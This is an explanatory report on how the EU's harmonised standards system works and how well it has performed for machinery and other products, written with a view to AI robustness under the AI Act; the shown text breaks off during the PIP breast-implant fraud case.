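# Can the EU's system of harmonised standards deliver AI robustness? The product-safety record and the AI Act

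## How does the EU turn a general safety requirement into a technical standard?

Many manufactured goods sold in the European Union, including toys, lifts and industrial presses, fall under laws that state what a product must achieve but not how to achieve it. Harmonised standards provide the technical detail, and private standards organisations write them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission publishes the reference of a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, national authorities must presume that a product made to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

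The EU adopted this method in 1985 under the name New Approach. In 2024 the AI Act extended it to high-risk AI systems, including their robustness, meaning their ability to keep performing acceptably despite errors, faults, unusual inputs and changed conditions. Whether the method suits such systems depends on its assumptions about products, many of which come from ministers' efforts to solve a trade problem forty years ago.

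### Why detailed legislation stalled

Before 1985 the European Community tried to write technical details into the law itself. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), an official handbook, attributes this "Old Approach" to national authorities' doubts that businesses were rigorous enough about health and safety. For some products, such as measuring instruments, public authorities issued the certificates of conformity themselves. Until 1986 every such law needed the agreement of all member states, so one government could block it over a single technical clause.

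In March 1985 Paul Channon, a British minister, told Parliament that technical harmonisation had been "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985). That December the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said in a written answer that objections from one or two member states frequently held up common technical standards (Hansard, 1985). From 1983 governments had to notify one another of draft technical rules and wait three months before adopting them. This slowed the growth of new trade barriers but did little to remove the old ones.

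The Court of Justice created the legal opening in 1979, when it ruled that Germany could not bar cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, for having less alcohol than the German minimum. The judges held that a product lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle move freely to the others. A government could keep it out only if it was pursuing a legitimate public interest by proportionate means.

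The European Commission draws three consequences from the case. First, if only a breach of "essential" requirements could justify a ban, European legislation no longer needed to contain any others. Second, the authorities now had to show that a product did not meet the essential requirements. Third, they had to accept goods they could not vouch for, so they wanted some reason to trust a foreign manufacturer's product, and the judgment did not provide one.

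### The 1985 resolution and what grew around it

The member states' ministers, meeting as the Council (1985), approved the New Approach in a resolution of 7 May. It has four principles. Legislation sets only the essential safety requirements. Standards organisations write the technical specifications, taking account of the current state of technology. Those specifications remain voluntary. National authorities must presume that a product made to the specifications meets the essential requirements, but a producer who does not follow them must prove that its product meets those requirements.

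The ministers added two conditions for the system to work. The standards had to offer a guarantee of quality with regard to the essential requirements, and public authorities had to keep intact their responsibility for safety. These conditions are in tension because a government hands the technical detail to private bodies but stays answerable for the result. The Commission's power to review standards and the procedures for challenging them are meant to reconcile the two.

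A directive on electrical equipment already worked by reference to standards, so the method was not entirely new. The ministers wanted to settle "at a stroke" the rules for very large numbers of products, and in this the method did well. The European Commission counted some 27 directives made this way, against some 700 traditional ones for industrial products, and those 27 opened whole industrial sectors to free movement. Cars and food largely stayed under the older method.

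Negotiators soon found that requirements and standards alone did not make governments trust one another's products. The Council therefore added common procedures for assessing conformity in 1989 and 1990. In July 2008 the European Parliament and the Council adopted the New Legislative Framework, which gave accreditation (official checks on the competence of testing bodies) and market surveillance a legal basis. It also clarified what the CE marking means and provided a template for later product laws. A separate law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), governs how the Commission orders standards, judges them and deals with complaints about them.

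### From a requirement to a draft

Smith's *What are Essential Requirements?* quotes the Machinery Directive, which requires that a machine be "fitted for its function" and that people be able to operate, adjust and maintain it "without putting persons at risk". This requirement binds every manufacturer of a power press, for example, but it specifies no dimensions, forces or tests.

In 1985 the Council said that essential requirements had to be precise enough to create enforceable obligations and to let a certification body certify a product against them "straight away", even if no standard existed. On that view, a standard helps people apply a requirement that already has a definite meaning. If the requirement is too vague for a certifier to use on its own, the people who write the standard are deciding what the law means in practice.

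The Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to one or more of three recognised organisations: CEN, which covers most fields, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. The request sets out what the standard must contain and when it is due. Before issuing it, the Commission consults those organisations, a committee of the member states, and groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. An organisation that receives the request has a month to accept or refuse it. Under a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may make that decision or adopt the finished standard, so companies have no direct vote on either.

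A technical committee of experts appointed by the national bodies drafts the standard by consensus. Many of these experts work in industry. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the European Commission how it oversees standards for the AI Act. In its reply, the Commission defended industry's role, arguing that writing technical specifications requires industrial expertise and that companies are their main users. Commission officials attend meetings as non-voting observers. They explain the law and warn of problems, but they do not draft, and they have no power over the technical content as long as the procedure is correct and the text matches the legislation. For the power press, the committee turns "without putting persons at risk" into a distance between a guard and the moving tool, a maximum stopping time, and a way of measuring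 both.

The draft then goes to public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment through the national bodies. Those bodies vote formally, and CEN or CENELEC ratifies the result. An annex to the standard, usually lettered ZA or ZZ, contains a table that matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements they serve. Manufacturers need this table to see how far the standard's legal benefit extends.

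This process takes six years on average, according to the Commission, which wants to cut it to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Delays in standard-setting rank fifth among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). On 6 October 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026), the Commission proposed a law that would set clearer deadlines and let interim documents support conformity before the full standard is finished. It would also clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts itself. The new law would repeal Regulation 1025/2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026), but Parliament and the Council must agree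 to it first, so the 2012 rules still apply.

### What the Commission checks before citation

The Commission and the standards organisation check the finished standard against the request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish its reference "without delay". The Commission can use outside consultants for the technical review, but for the AI standards it has chosen its own staff, with help from its Joint Research Centre. In both cases, the reviewers use the consultants' checklist, which the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC.

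Under that checklist, a standard must be coherent with EU legislation and must not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably. Three other criteria, which the European Commission described to the Ombudsman, determine whether anyone could use the standard to judge a product.

The standard's text must leave no room for arbitrary choices. A minimum distance in millimetres meets this requirement, but "provide adequate guarding" leaves the reader to decide what is adequate. A clause without a number could presumably still meet it if two competent engineers would reach the same decision from reading it.

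Tests must be reproducible and appropriate, so that people can use them to show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A test can be reproducible without being appropriate. Two laboratories that measure the stopping time of the same press should get the same figure, but the test is appropriate only if the stopping time is related to whether the press crushes a hand.

Finally, requirements must concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the "economic operator", which in EU law means the company that makes or sells the product. A rule that the manufacturer must employ qualified engineers and hold a yearly risk review may be sensible, but an inspector cannot use it to check whether the guard on a press is in the right place. The ISO 9000 series on quality management, which covers company processes, does form part of some assessment procedures.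 It helps an assessor judge how reliably a firm produces, but the safety requirements for the product itself still have to come from elsewhere.

A standard for AI robustness has to satisfy the same criteria. The Commission already used them in February 2025 to review all the draft standards for the AI Act.

### What the presumption does, and why firms want it

A harmonised standard gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Until then it is an ordinary voluntary document, whatever its quality. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards organisations could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". Citation can come months or even years after a standard is published. The Commission now places references in the Official Journal's legislative series, a change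 it made after the Court of Justice's 2016 James Elliott judgment on the legal status of harmonised standards.

Once a standard has been cited, a product that conforms to it has the presumption of conformity. British regulations of 2016, which applied one of the EU's product directives, set out the limits of this presumption. Equipment that conforms to all or part of a cited standard is presumed to meet only the essential requirements which that standard or part covers, and the presumption "is rebuttable".

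A cited standard helps show compliance only with the requirements it covers, so following one on guards does not help the manufacturer of the press show that it meets requirements on noise. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, guidance from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, warns that even a cited standard may not cover every necessary aspect, and advises users to look at all the available information on how complete a standard is. Where a cited standard makes another document indispensable through a "normative reference", that document also becomes part of the route to compliance, to the extent that the standard refers to it.

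The presumption determines who has to prove what, but it is rebuttable, so an authority with good evidence that the press is dangerous can still overturn it. In 1985 the ministers also agreed that if an authority with good grounds for doubt asked for the test data and the manufacturer refused, the refusal alone was sufficient reason to doubt the presumption. The European Commission was therefore imprecise when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant".

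Nobody is legally required to use a standard. The European Parliament and Council define a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A manufacturer may use an international standard, a sector's own code or an in-house method, but it must then demonstrate that its method meets each legal requirement. According to the European Commission's guide, it must more often than not do so through an outside assessor. In 1985 the Council said that a firm that departed from the standards, "for example in cases of innovation", would need an attestation from an independent body.

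With a cited standard, the manufacturer, the test house and the inspector all work from the same criteria, which is very useful to a company with a delivery date. Most firms therefore have good reason to treat the standard as the normal reading of the law, even though it is voluntary, so a flaw in it can affect a whole industry.

### Assessment, marking and inspection

Every manufacturer has to assess conformity before selling a product, with or without a standard. EU lawmakers choose the procedure for each kind of product from a set of options called modules. Under the lightest, internal control or self-assessment, the manufacturer checks the design, compiles the technical documentation and declares conformity on its own responsibility. Under the strictest, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, examines the design and audits a full quality system.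 Lawmakers tend to choose stricter procedures for products with more serious risks or more complex technology. They also consider cost, since certifying each item of a mass-produced product makes little sense.

Manufacturers can sometimes choose between modules, and the choice may depend on whether they follow harmonised standards. Under some laws, a firm that follows them can use a simpler procedure, often declaring conformity itself, while a firm that does not must go to an outside body. This can save a lot of money and time, and it is reasonable if the standard is good. If the standard is weak, the requirements are too low and there is no outside body that might notice the problem.

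The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the law, even where a notified body has taken part in the assessment. Shoppers often mistake it for an official seal of approval.

Governments mostly inspect products after they go on sale. The 1985 resolution generally barred governments from checking products before sale unless a directive provided for it. In exchange, the ministers accepted that authorities would need to spot-check products on the market, which is known as market surveillance. Inspectors can take the press off the market, and their findings are also one of the main ways people learn that a standard does not work.

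### Correcting a bad standard

If the guard distance in the standard turns out to be too short, a member state can lodge a formal objection explaining in detail why the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The European Parliament has also been able to object since 2012, on the grounds, according to its own summary of the law, that it makes legislation on an equal footing with the Council. The Commission decides after consulting a committee or other experts. If it has not yet cited the standard, it can publish the reference, publish it with a restriction or refuse to publish it. If it has already cited the standard, it can maintain, restrict or withdraw the reference. A restriction allows the Commission to keep the sound part of a standard in force and deny the presumption of conformity to the part that fails.

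The committee of member states only advises the Commission on whether to cite a standard, but it can vote to block a decision to restrict or withdraw an existing citation. It is therefore easier for the Commission to refuse to cite a bad standard than to withdraw its citation later. The Commission does not rewrite the text in either case, but it can ask the standards organisation for a revision, which requires another round of drafting and voting.

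Under the safeguard clause, an authority that finds the press dangerous must act against it, whatever certificates it has, and must tell the Commission why. The Council's scheme gave three possible reasons: the product did not meet the essential requirements, the manufacturer applied the standard incorrectly, or the standard itself had a shortcoming. If the Commission finds the measure justified, the other member states must also keep the product off their markets. If the standard is at fault, the case goes through the same review as a formal objection.

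This arrangement is sensible on paper, but it relies on someone noticing when a standard is flawed. Once a standard has passed the Commission's review, correcting it depends on an authority having time to test products, an accident exposing the flaw, or a government caring enough about one clause to write the detailed explanation.

### What the method takes for granted

The ministers of 1985 called their method a general principle whose validity people would have to assess in practice, area by area, and they listed criteria for the areas it would suit. Essential requirements had to be genuinely separable from manufacturing specifications, standards had to be able to cover the field, and the products had to be similar enough to share requirements. The ministers thought the approach "would have little sense" if protecting the public meant putting a large number of specifications into the law.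 The European Commission repeated much the same criteria in 2022.

Behind these lie four conditions that nobody needed to spell out for presses and electrical appliances.

Product-safety standards deal with known hazards. Each directive has to define the kinds of danger it is meant to prevent, and lawmakers cannot define a danger they have not thought of. A committee can set a guard distance for a press because people know how a press can injure a hand and how far an arm can reach.

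Consensus drafting works when engineers already agree on the state of the art and mainly need to write it down. If they disagree, the committee either produces nothing or settles on wording loose enough for everyone to accept. The Commission's first criterion rules out such loose wording. Smith contrasts physical products, which have well-established safety parameters, with AI systems, for which people still have to work out how to define and measure "accuracy" and "robustness" across very different tasks.

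For the properties that matter for safety to be verifiable, there has to be a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. Passing that test also has to be good evidence that the product is safe in use, including in situations the laboratory did not try.

The product also stays as it was when the manufacturer assessed it. The main checks come before sale, and the 1985 resolution refers to products that are "properly installed and maintained" and used for their intended purpose. Machines wear, but mostly predictably enough to schedule maintenance. For example, a guard placed far enough from the tool at the time of assessment will still be at a safe distance a year later, unless somebody moves it.

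## How well have harmonised standards worked for machinery?

Machinery meets those four conditions about as well as any product can. The first Machinery Directive dates from 1989, so there has been plenty of time to see how well the method works. If harmonised standards had failed for machinery, we could hardly expect much of them for AI.

On the whole they seem to have worked, although the evidence is much thinner than three decades of practice would lead one to expect.

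### Three layers of standards

The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018), a review of how the law performed from 2010 to 2016, gives the number of harmonised standards for machinery as over 700 in one passage and about 800 in another. Around 30% of them derive from international standards, which is why many carry ISO numbers. Machinery standards come in three types, A, B and C.

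A-type standards set out concepts and design principles for all machinery. The central one is ISO 12100, on risk assessment. The designer first defines the limits of the machine, such as who will use it, for what, and how they might foreseeably misuse it. The designer then lists the hazards at every stage from installation to scrapping, and estimates each risk from the severity of the harm and its likelihood. If a risk is too high, the designer must first try to remove it by changing the design, then fit guards or protective devices, and rely on warnings and instructions only for the risks that remain.

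B-type standards supply the guard distances and failure rates that ISO 12100 leaves out. Each deals with one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. For example, ISO 13855 covers the distance between a protective device and the danger, and ISO 13849 covers the reliability of safety-related control systems. Each C-type standard deals with one category of machine, such as mechanical presses. Its committee has analysed the typical hazards of that machine and chosen the safeguards, and the standard takes precedence where it differs from the general ones.

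The layers also differ in their legal effect. A C-type standard gives the fullest presumption of conformity. ISO 12100 alone cannot do this, because following a method for finding hazards does not prove that the manufacturer dealt with them. A B-type standard on guards helps only if a C-type standard or the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows that this kind of guard suits the machine.

The arrangement saves a lot of work, because the committees for presses and saws can use the same figure for the speed of a hand. But a wrong figure in a B-type standard can end up in hundreds of machines. The arrangement is also expensive for small firms. One respondent to the Commission's consultation said that most standards cost €50 to €200 each, and that a firm usually needs several A- and B-type standards to understand a single C-type one.

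### A light curtain on a press

A light curtain is a row of infrared beams across the opening of a machine. When a hand interrupts a beam on a press, the sensor signals a logic unit, which switches an actuator, here a valve, to release the clutch and apply the brake.

The press has to stop before the hand reaches the tool. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 assumes that a hand moves at 2 metres per second over short distances. If the light curtain can detect an object 14 mm wide and the press takes 0.2 seconds to stop after a beam breaks, the curtain must stand at least 2,000 × 0.2 = 400 mm from the tool. A coarser curtain has to stand further back, because fingers can reach further through it before they break a beam.

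All of this assumes that the curtain works. ISO 13849-1 addresses the chance that it fails, and sorts safety functions into five performance levels by their average rate of dangerous failure. A dangerous failure here is one that would leave the press running when a hand enters. Faults that stop the press unnecessarily are not counted, since they cost money but hurt nobody.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
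|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Suppose the sensor has a dangerous failure rate of 1×10⁻⁷ per hour, the logic unit 5×10⁻⁸ and the actuator 2×10⁻⁷. The press needs all three to stop, so a dangerous failure in any one of them disables the safety function, and for rates this small the designer can simply add them:

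1×10⁻⁷ + 0.5×10⁻⁷ + 2×10⁻⁷ = 3.5×10⁻⁷ per hour

That falls in the band for level d. If a thousand such presses each ran for 4,000 hours a year, their owners could expect between one and two dangerous failures a year among them. A failure would injure someone only if they reached in before anyone noticed the fault. The actuator accounts for more than half of the total, so a designer improving the system would start there. But improving the actuator alone could not bring the system to level e, because the sensor by itself uses up the whole allowance for that level.

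Under ISO 13849-1, the designer works out the required performance level from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. A press needs level e if it can crush a hand and the operator reaches in on every stroke with no time to pull back. If people reach in only rarely, level d may be enough. For many machines, the C-type standard fixes the required level, so manufacturers do not each have to work it out themselves.

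The failure rates come from testing and experience with large numbers of parts. Makers of sensors and logic units usually calculate a figure for the whole device from failure data on its components. For parts that wear with use, such as valves, the calculation starts from the number of operations after which 10% of a sample have failed dangerously. ISO 13849-1 gives a typical figure of 20 million operations for pneumatic valves made according to good engineering practice. A press that cycles every 15 seconds for 16 hours a day, 240 days a year, operates its valve 921,600 times a year. The standard's formula gives an average time to dangerous failure of 20,000,000 ÷ (0.1 × 921,600), or about 217 years.

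The standard caps that figure at 100 years for a single valve of this kind, however good the data are. This works out at about 1.1×10⁻⁶ failures per hour, or level c at best. To reach the 2×10⁻⁷ in the example, the designer would need something like two valves that monitor each other. The figure also depends on how heavily the owner uses the press. At twice the rate of use, the valve would reach its 10% point in about 11 years instead of 22, and the owner would have to replace it within the 20-year life that the standard normally assumes.

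The sum is therefore only part of the assessment. For level d, designers typically use two channels, so that a single fault does not disable the safety function. Self-tests in such a design must catch at least 60% of dangerous faults. The designer also has to prevent one event, such as a voltage surge or dirty air in the valves, from disabling both channels. The standard has a scored checklist for this, with a pass mark of 65 out of 100.

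Mistakes in the specification or the software have no hourly failure rate, because they are present from the start and cause a failure whenever the right conditions arise. ISO 13849-1 addresses them through rules on how engineers specify, write, review and test the software. Even in this part of machinery safety, which is the most quantitative, the numbers cover only random hardware failures.

### Did machines get safer?

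Accidents at work fell steeply in the years the evaluation examined. In manufacturing, construction and agriculture combined, the European Commission found 767 fewer deaths in 2013 than in 2008 (a fall of 29%) and 472,718 fewer non-fatal accidents (28%). Both figures allow for changes in employment. Among plant and machine operators and assemblers, the number of accidents fell by 46%.

It is impossible to tell how much of this is due to the Directive. Public accident records typically give the type of injury, the industry and the victim's occupation, but not whether a machine was involved, let alone whether the machine or the user was at fault. The Commission accepted that it could not establish a clear link. A clean before-and-after comparison is not possible either, because the 2006 version of the Directive, which applied from the end of 2009, continued a system that had existed for two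 decades. The period also includes a deep recession, and adjusting for the number of workers may not remove the effect of idle factories and shorter shifts.

The same document later compares savings of about €401 million a year from fewer accidents with costs of about €136 million from the Directive, and concludes that the savings far outweigh the costs. This ratio is unreliable because it credits the Directive with the entire fall in accidents, even though the document states earlier that nobody can do this. A footnote mentions that work culture or better health care could have contributed.

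Even if the Directive were proven to have an effect, that would not show that the standards caused it. The evaluation does not separate the effect of the standards from those of employers' duties, insurance, automation or the essential requirements themselves, and its data would not have allowed it to. It also notes that standardisation and conformity assessment would probably exist in some form without the Directive. To measure a standard's effect, researchers would need injury records that identify the machine, so that they could compare models built just before and just after a clause changed.

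Some accident records at least identify the tool involved. The Joint Action 2015 GPSD's *Final Technical Report, Power Tools 2, Handheld electrical circular saws* (2018) analyses data from French emergency departments, which include 481 accidents with circular saws among 335,566 accidents at home in 2012–2014. A quarter of the victims needed hospital admission. The data don't show whether the saws met the standard. Future data may be better, because the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation required governments to send accident data to the Commission by July 2025 and every five years after that. The Regulation replaces the Directive in January 2027.

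The evaluation relies heavily on opinion. About 70% of those who answered the question thought machinery accidents had decreased, and nearly three-quarters of respondents thought the Directive had largely or entirely achieved its safety objective. However, companies and industry associations made up 61% of those consulted, while workers, consumers and their representatives made up only 17%. Industry opinion is more useful on whether the standards are practical, because companies work with them. On that point, 83% of respondents rated the standards good or very good at keeping up with technology, but they rated the availability of standards for new and innovative products poorly.

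### What inspectors find

Inspection figures look worse but are easy to misread. The European Commission reported that Austrian inspectors found non-compliance in 6% of cases and Danish inspectors in 79%. Machines circulate freely between the two countries, so the gap probably reflects how inspectors choose their targets more than what is on sale.

CEMATEX (2026), which represents European makers of textile machinery, reports that three in four inspections in the EU's shared market surveillance database detect a non-compliant machine. It also says these inspections always follow warnings or complaints from customers, competitors or other authorities. A sample selected this way will contain many non-compliant machines.

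In the circular-saw project, ten authorities from nine member states sent 100 saws to a laboratory, which tested them against two harmonised standards, one for power tools generally and one for this type of saw. Half passed every test. Another quarter had a few faults, mostly under one or two clauses. The most common faults overall were missing instructions and safety warnings. Some saws had deficient blade guards, and a couple had enclosures that broke, creating a risk of electrocution. Joint Action 2015 GPSD warns that the results are not a statistically valid picture of the market, because inspectors looked for unsafe saws.

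A saw's failure to meet a standard is not evidence against the standard. If anything, the project shows one of the method's strengths, since authorities from nine countries could agree on what to test and what counted as a failure. But inspectors rarely check most products. In 19 countries for which it had data, the European Commission counted an average of 7,168 machinery inspections a year between 2010 and 2013. Bulgaria carried out 951 a year, and Italy, which has one of the largest machinery industries in Europe, carried out only 103. About three-quarters of the businesses consulted had not had a machinery inspection in five years.

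This matters more because independent bodies do not check most machines before sale. Industry respondents' answers suggested that manufacturers assessed their own products in roughly 90% of cases. For most machines, safety therefore depends on a competent manufacturer following a good standard.

In a joint inspection of chainsaws and vehicle lifts by 13 member states, products that a notified body had examined had significantly more technical faults than self-assessed ones. Every product with no technical faults was self-assessed. Both types of machine were on the Directive's list of riskier categories, which manufacturers could assess themselves only if they followed harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. The result could therefore mean that a complete standard protects people better than an outside examiner does. It could also mean that manufacturers went to notified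 bodies when their designs were difficult or unusual. The evaluation gives no figures that would help decide between these explanations.

### A standard that let drivers miss people

EN 474-1 contains the general safety requirements for earth-moving machinery such as excavators and loaders. Before 2015, one person sent the European Parliament two petitions about fatal accidents in Germany involving earth-moving machines that complied with the standard. The petitioner blamed the accidents on poor visibility from the driving position.

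According to CECE (2017), the association of European construction equipment makers, the Commission notified a formal objection to the standard on 27 March 2014. The Commission examined the standard with member states' representatives and concluded that machines built to it did not give drivers enough visibility to work without risk to themselves or others. A little over nine months after the notification, on 7 January 2015, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015) kept the standard on the list but removed the presumption of conformity from the clause on the operator's field of view.

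The clause relied on ISO 5006, under which testers place lamps where the driver's eyes would be and measure the shadows that the machine casts around it. Two laboratories should get much the same result from this test, but the Commission doubted whether a machine that passed it was safe around people on foot.

The restriction did not make existing designs illegal, but manufacturers now had to supply more detailed evidence that their machines met the Directive, as the German commission KAN explains. CECE (2016) stressed that no market surveillance authority had taken safeguard action against an earth-moving machine over visibility, and that the challenge had not come from those authorities. The manufacturers offered this in their defence, but it also shows that routine inspection had not forced action on the problem. This is not very surprising, because inspectors often test products against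 the harmonised standards, as they did with the circular saws, and a machine that follows a bad clause will pass those tests.

Fixing the standard took much longer than restricting it. Thierbach reported in *Earthmoving machinery* that there was an agreement to prepare an interim amendment to ISO 5006, which the market surveillance authorities had proposed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1863* (2019) removed the restricted version of EN 474-1 from the list as of September 2020. A new edition, CEN's *Earth-moving machinery* (2022), was approved on 14 February 2022, more than seven years after the restriction, and still had to be cited.

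Work on the standard has since run into trouble again. CECE (2025) complained in October that the Commission's process for assessing draft standards was stopping experts from progressing an amendment meant to resolve safety problems in the EN 474 series. CECE speaks for one side of that dispute, but stricter review before citation can delay corrections to a standard as well as catch mistakes.

### The lawnmower and the missing 33 millimetres

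The second case concerns a standard for electric lawnmowers that had already been improved. The Machinery Directive requires guards to be "located at an adequate distance from the danger zone". The 2006 version of the standard, EN 60335-2-77, gave no precise minimum distance between the blade and the rear wall of its housing. The 2010 version set a minimum of 120 mm.

In April 2013 Latvia's consumer authority obtained several electric mowers of one model made by the Italian firm Global Garden Products. A Slovenian laboratory tested one against the 2010 standard and measured the gap at 87 mm. The manufacturer replied that it had followed the 2006 standard, and a German notified body had examined the mower on that basis. Latvia still prohibited its sale, and in June 2015 the Commission found the ban justified.

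In *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017), the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decision. The Commission had cited the new standard in April 2011 without stating when the old one would lose its effect, but a note in the Official Journal referred readers to the standards organisation's withdrawal date, 1 September 2013. Manufacturers could therefore rely on either version for nearly two and a half years. The Commission argued that the old citation had lapsed with an earlier directive in December 2009. But it had never expressly repealed the citation, and the court held that companies must be able to foresee which rules apply to them.

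The judges added that, on the Commission's reading, manufacturers would have had about 200 fewer standards available when the 2006 Directive took effect. The number did not return to a comparable level until April 2011.

The Court did not find that the mower was safe. Latvia could still have rebutted the presumption by showing that a gap of 87 mm breached the Directive itself. But it had assessed the mower only against the 2010 standard, so nobody had established whether 87 mm was adequate. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1892* (2018) reversed the Commission's earlier position and declared the ban unjustified, exactly five years after Latvia had first acted. The manufacturer had stopped making the mower before the dispute began.

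An overlap between old and new standards is reasonable, because manufacturers cannot redesign their products overnight. But during the overlap, the older design is still legally presumed to be good enough, even though engineers have agreed on a safer one. The judges pointed out that the Commission could have shortened the overlap by publishing an earlier end date. The vagueness of the 2006 text also helped the manufacturer. Because the standard gave no number, a mower with a smaller gap could comply, and the authority had to prove what "adequate" meant.

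### How big is a hand?

Germany raised two more recent objections, which the Commission notified on 27 September 2023. They show how much the process depends on the available evidence.

The first concerned EN 50434, a 2014 standard for household garden shredders, and the risk that they might throw objects out. Germany wanted the Commission to remove the standard from the list. By April 2025 the Commission had decided to restrict the citation instead but had not yet published the restriction, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). The UK government (2026), which has kept its own list since leaving the EU, restricted the same standard in March 2026 for machines whose shredding parts can turn more than 300 times a minute.

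The second objection concerned whether EN 60335-1, the general safety standard for household appliances, allowed a hand to touch moving parts. The Commission decided not to pursue it for the time being, because the information was conflicting and nobody had up-to-date measurements of European hands and fingers. A study for the Commission had screened around 300 standards and found that most did not use current body measurements. Germany indicated that it could accept a delay while experts looked into how to collect new data.

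The lack of up-to-date body measurements is surprising in such a mature field. Finger size determines how wide an opening in a guard can be, and arm length determines how far the guard must be from the hazard. The population has changed since earlier committees took their measurements, and more women now do jobs that men used to do almost exclusively. Most of the old distances may still be safe, since designers usually leave a margin. But eighteen months after notifying a specific complaint about one of them, the Commission could not settle it because it lacked measurements.

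### How far the four conditions held

The condition about known hazards, one of the four behind the method, held for ordinary machines but less well for newer technologies. Respondents to the 2018 evaluation named collaborative robots, automated vehicles and additive manufacturing among the areas that lacked standards, and the Commission confirmed the gap for 3D printers. CECIMO (2019), the European machine-tool association, credits the New Approach with letting the Directive cope well with new technology, which is a fair judgement of the past. When the European Commission asked about innovation, 61% of respondents thought the Directive had largely or entirely taken account of new technology at the outset, but only 49% expected it to cope as well over the next ten years.

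The machinery record contains almost nothing about safety functions that rely on AI. In April 2025 the standards organisations' representative told the Commission's expert group that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. CEN's draft amendment to the earth-moving machinery standard, *EN 474-1:2022/prA1*, would state that the standard does not cover autonomous mobile machinery. The 2023 Regulation makes outside assessment compulsory for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" (European Commission, *Annexes to COM(2021)202*, 2023).

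Engineers also agreed on the state of the art often enough to produce hundreds of usable standards, though what they agreed on was sometimes wrong, as with EN 474-1. Respondents to the evaluation complained that a few large multinationals often dominate the committees and that users and public authorities have too few seats.

The greatest advantage of machinery standards was that they could rely on verifiable tests. Distances, stopping times and hardware failure rates can be measured or calculated, and the results are usually closely related to the risk of injury. That relationship was weaker for driver visibility, where a machine could pass a repeatable test and still leave the driver unable to see someone nearby. The committee, the Commission's reviewers and the inspectors all missed the problem, or at least did not act on it, until people had died.

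Machines stayed stable enough that assessing them before sale made sense, and engineers could plan for wear. But standards can become outdated as knowledge changes, even if the machine doesn't, as the hand measurements and the lawnmower gap show. A change of legislation can also interrupt the supply of cited standards.

That last problem has come back. After a Court of Justice judgment in March 2024 on public access to standards, CEN and CENELEC stopped offering machinery standards for citation because of copyright concerns. They resumed in October 2024 with standards of European origin, but in April 2025 the status of standards based on international texts was still uncertain. These include most A- and B-type machinery standards, which the C-type standards build on. In 2026 the trade publication Packaging Gateway reported another update to the list under the old Directive. Draft minutes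 from the European Commission (2026) show that the first citation decision under the new Regulation had still not been made in April, nine months before that Regulation applies. For some riskier categories of machine, manufacturers will have to go to a notified body if no cited standard covers all the requirements, and the Commission has told industry that it cannot waive this obligation on the grounds that the standards are late.

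## Where have harmonised standards failed or fallen behind in other products?

The machinery disputes mostly concerned a single clause each, and engineers could often settle them by measurement. Other sectors have had bigger problems. A maker of breast implants deceived its notified body for years. In construction, the citation of new standards almost stopped. Standards for connected devices, such as baby monitors, gained legal effect only six months before the law applied, and the Commission withheld the presumption of conformity from parts of them.

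Of these cases, only connected devices had standards whose technical content was too weak. The implant scandal resulted from fraud and poor checking, and the problems in construction were largely legal.

### A fraud that the auditors missed

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants in dozens of countries. Its technical file described a medical-grade gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. French authorities uncovered this in 2010, and the company became insolvent. It is commonly estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants, about 30,000 of them in France. Nobody knows the exact figure because few countries kept a register of implants. In 2013 a court in Marseille convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud.

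The 1993 directive on medical devices required a notified body, rather than the manufacturer, to assess breast implants. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which examined the design file and audited the quality system. This was one of the strictest procedures under the New Approach. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and PIP knew about each visit in advance. The auditors never tested an implant or went through the company's business records. Mas later told police that employees hid the evidence before the auditors arrived.

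Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. She could not recover anything from PIP, which was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. For example, a factory that makes 100,000 implants of 300 grams each needs about 30 tonnes of gel. If it has invoices for only a few tonnes of approved gel, the rest must have come from somewhere else.

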